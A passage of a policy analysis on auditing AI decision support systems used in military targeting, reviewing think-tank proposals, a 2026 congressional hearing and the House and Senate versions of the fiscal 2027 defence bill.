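In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways say they want Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support systems. For each engagement that involves an AI-generated target, they propose one named accountable person, careful review of the target by operators at every stage, and logs that auditors can use. They also call for legal reviews, more testing, standards for buying such systems, and better training.

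The logs would help most with gradual errors. Naming a responsible person makes it clear who answers for a strike, but not why it went wrong. Requiring careful review of every target is a good rule, but it may fail in practice because staff sign off whether or not they follow it. The memo recommends testing in time-pressured scenarios, and these tests could cover any of the four designs if the testers measured people's decisions as well as the software's.

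CSET's proposal that units document system flaws and user mistakes would cover both the machine and the people using it. Such reports can help explain an error after someone finds it, but auditors need random samples of decisions to find the errors nobody reported.

Blanchard and Bruun's paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compares decision support systems with autonomous weapons to help governments judge where the two need similar rules. The comparison is useful here because a test of decision support has to include the people who use it, rather than concentrate on the machine as a test of an autonomous weapon can.

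The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has argued for repeated assessment, in which a military keeps re-examining a system while using it instead of relying on one approval beforehand. Of these proposals, his fits gradual errors best, because a system that passed in January may no longer merit approval in June. How well repeated assessment works would depend on what the assessors measure. If they repeat only the original technical test, they could approve the software every month while the share of its mistakes that staff accept rises from 50 to 80 percent.

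On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. The commission can draw attention to a problem but does not write legislation, so any binding change has to come from elsewhere in Congress.

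### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Binding rules are most likely to come from the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. The House and Senate wrote different versions for fiscal 2027.

The House version would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 most directly, by requiring the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says this would include operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. The policy would have to address auditability and traceability, but the Pentagon would decide how. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls the extension a "big change". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information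 officer, supports oversight but worries that restrictions will outlast the weaknesses that justified them.

The Senate version is more specific. As Liang describes it, systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate section would require the Pentagon to assess how the use of AI affects essential military skills. This section comes closest to addressing the human half of the formula, because analysts who lose the skill to judge a file are likely to accept more wrong advice.

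Neither version appears to require any of the four audit designs. A repository of failures, like CSET's incident reports, would contain the errors that people noticed. Just Security finds that the Senate proposals behind the bill give little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision, and that few of them require reports of overreliance. "Data and logic" might cover the data version, the model version and the threshold, but not obviously what the analyst saw or how long she looked.

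Some of the separate Senate bills go further on particular points. Senator Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records relating to targeting decisions. Senator Gillibrand's, introduced on 2 June, would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI and send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. That review would help when a system behaves oddly, but it could miss gradual errors because their outputs look normal.

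Senator Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. This is a sensible test for a machine that acts alone. In decision support, however, people and software make decisions together, and comparing one with the other would not measure the error rate of their joint decisions.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The Senate version relies on the Pentagon's operational test office for testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. After such a cut, the office might still test new systems before use but have little capacity left to audit old ones.

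Huber (2026) reports in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that the armed services committees approved their versions in early June and that negotiators were still working on a final text in late November. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has complicated the talks. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that the hardest disputes will be over total spending and possible new military action against Iran, so the AI provisions may depend on a deal on other issues.

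Both versions also contain language to force the release of the Minab report. The House provision would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon maintained in October that the investigation was still going on, and as long as it decides when the report is complete, it could keep the 30-day period from ever starting.
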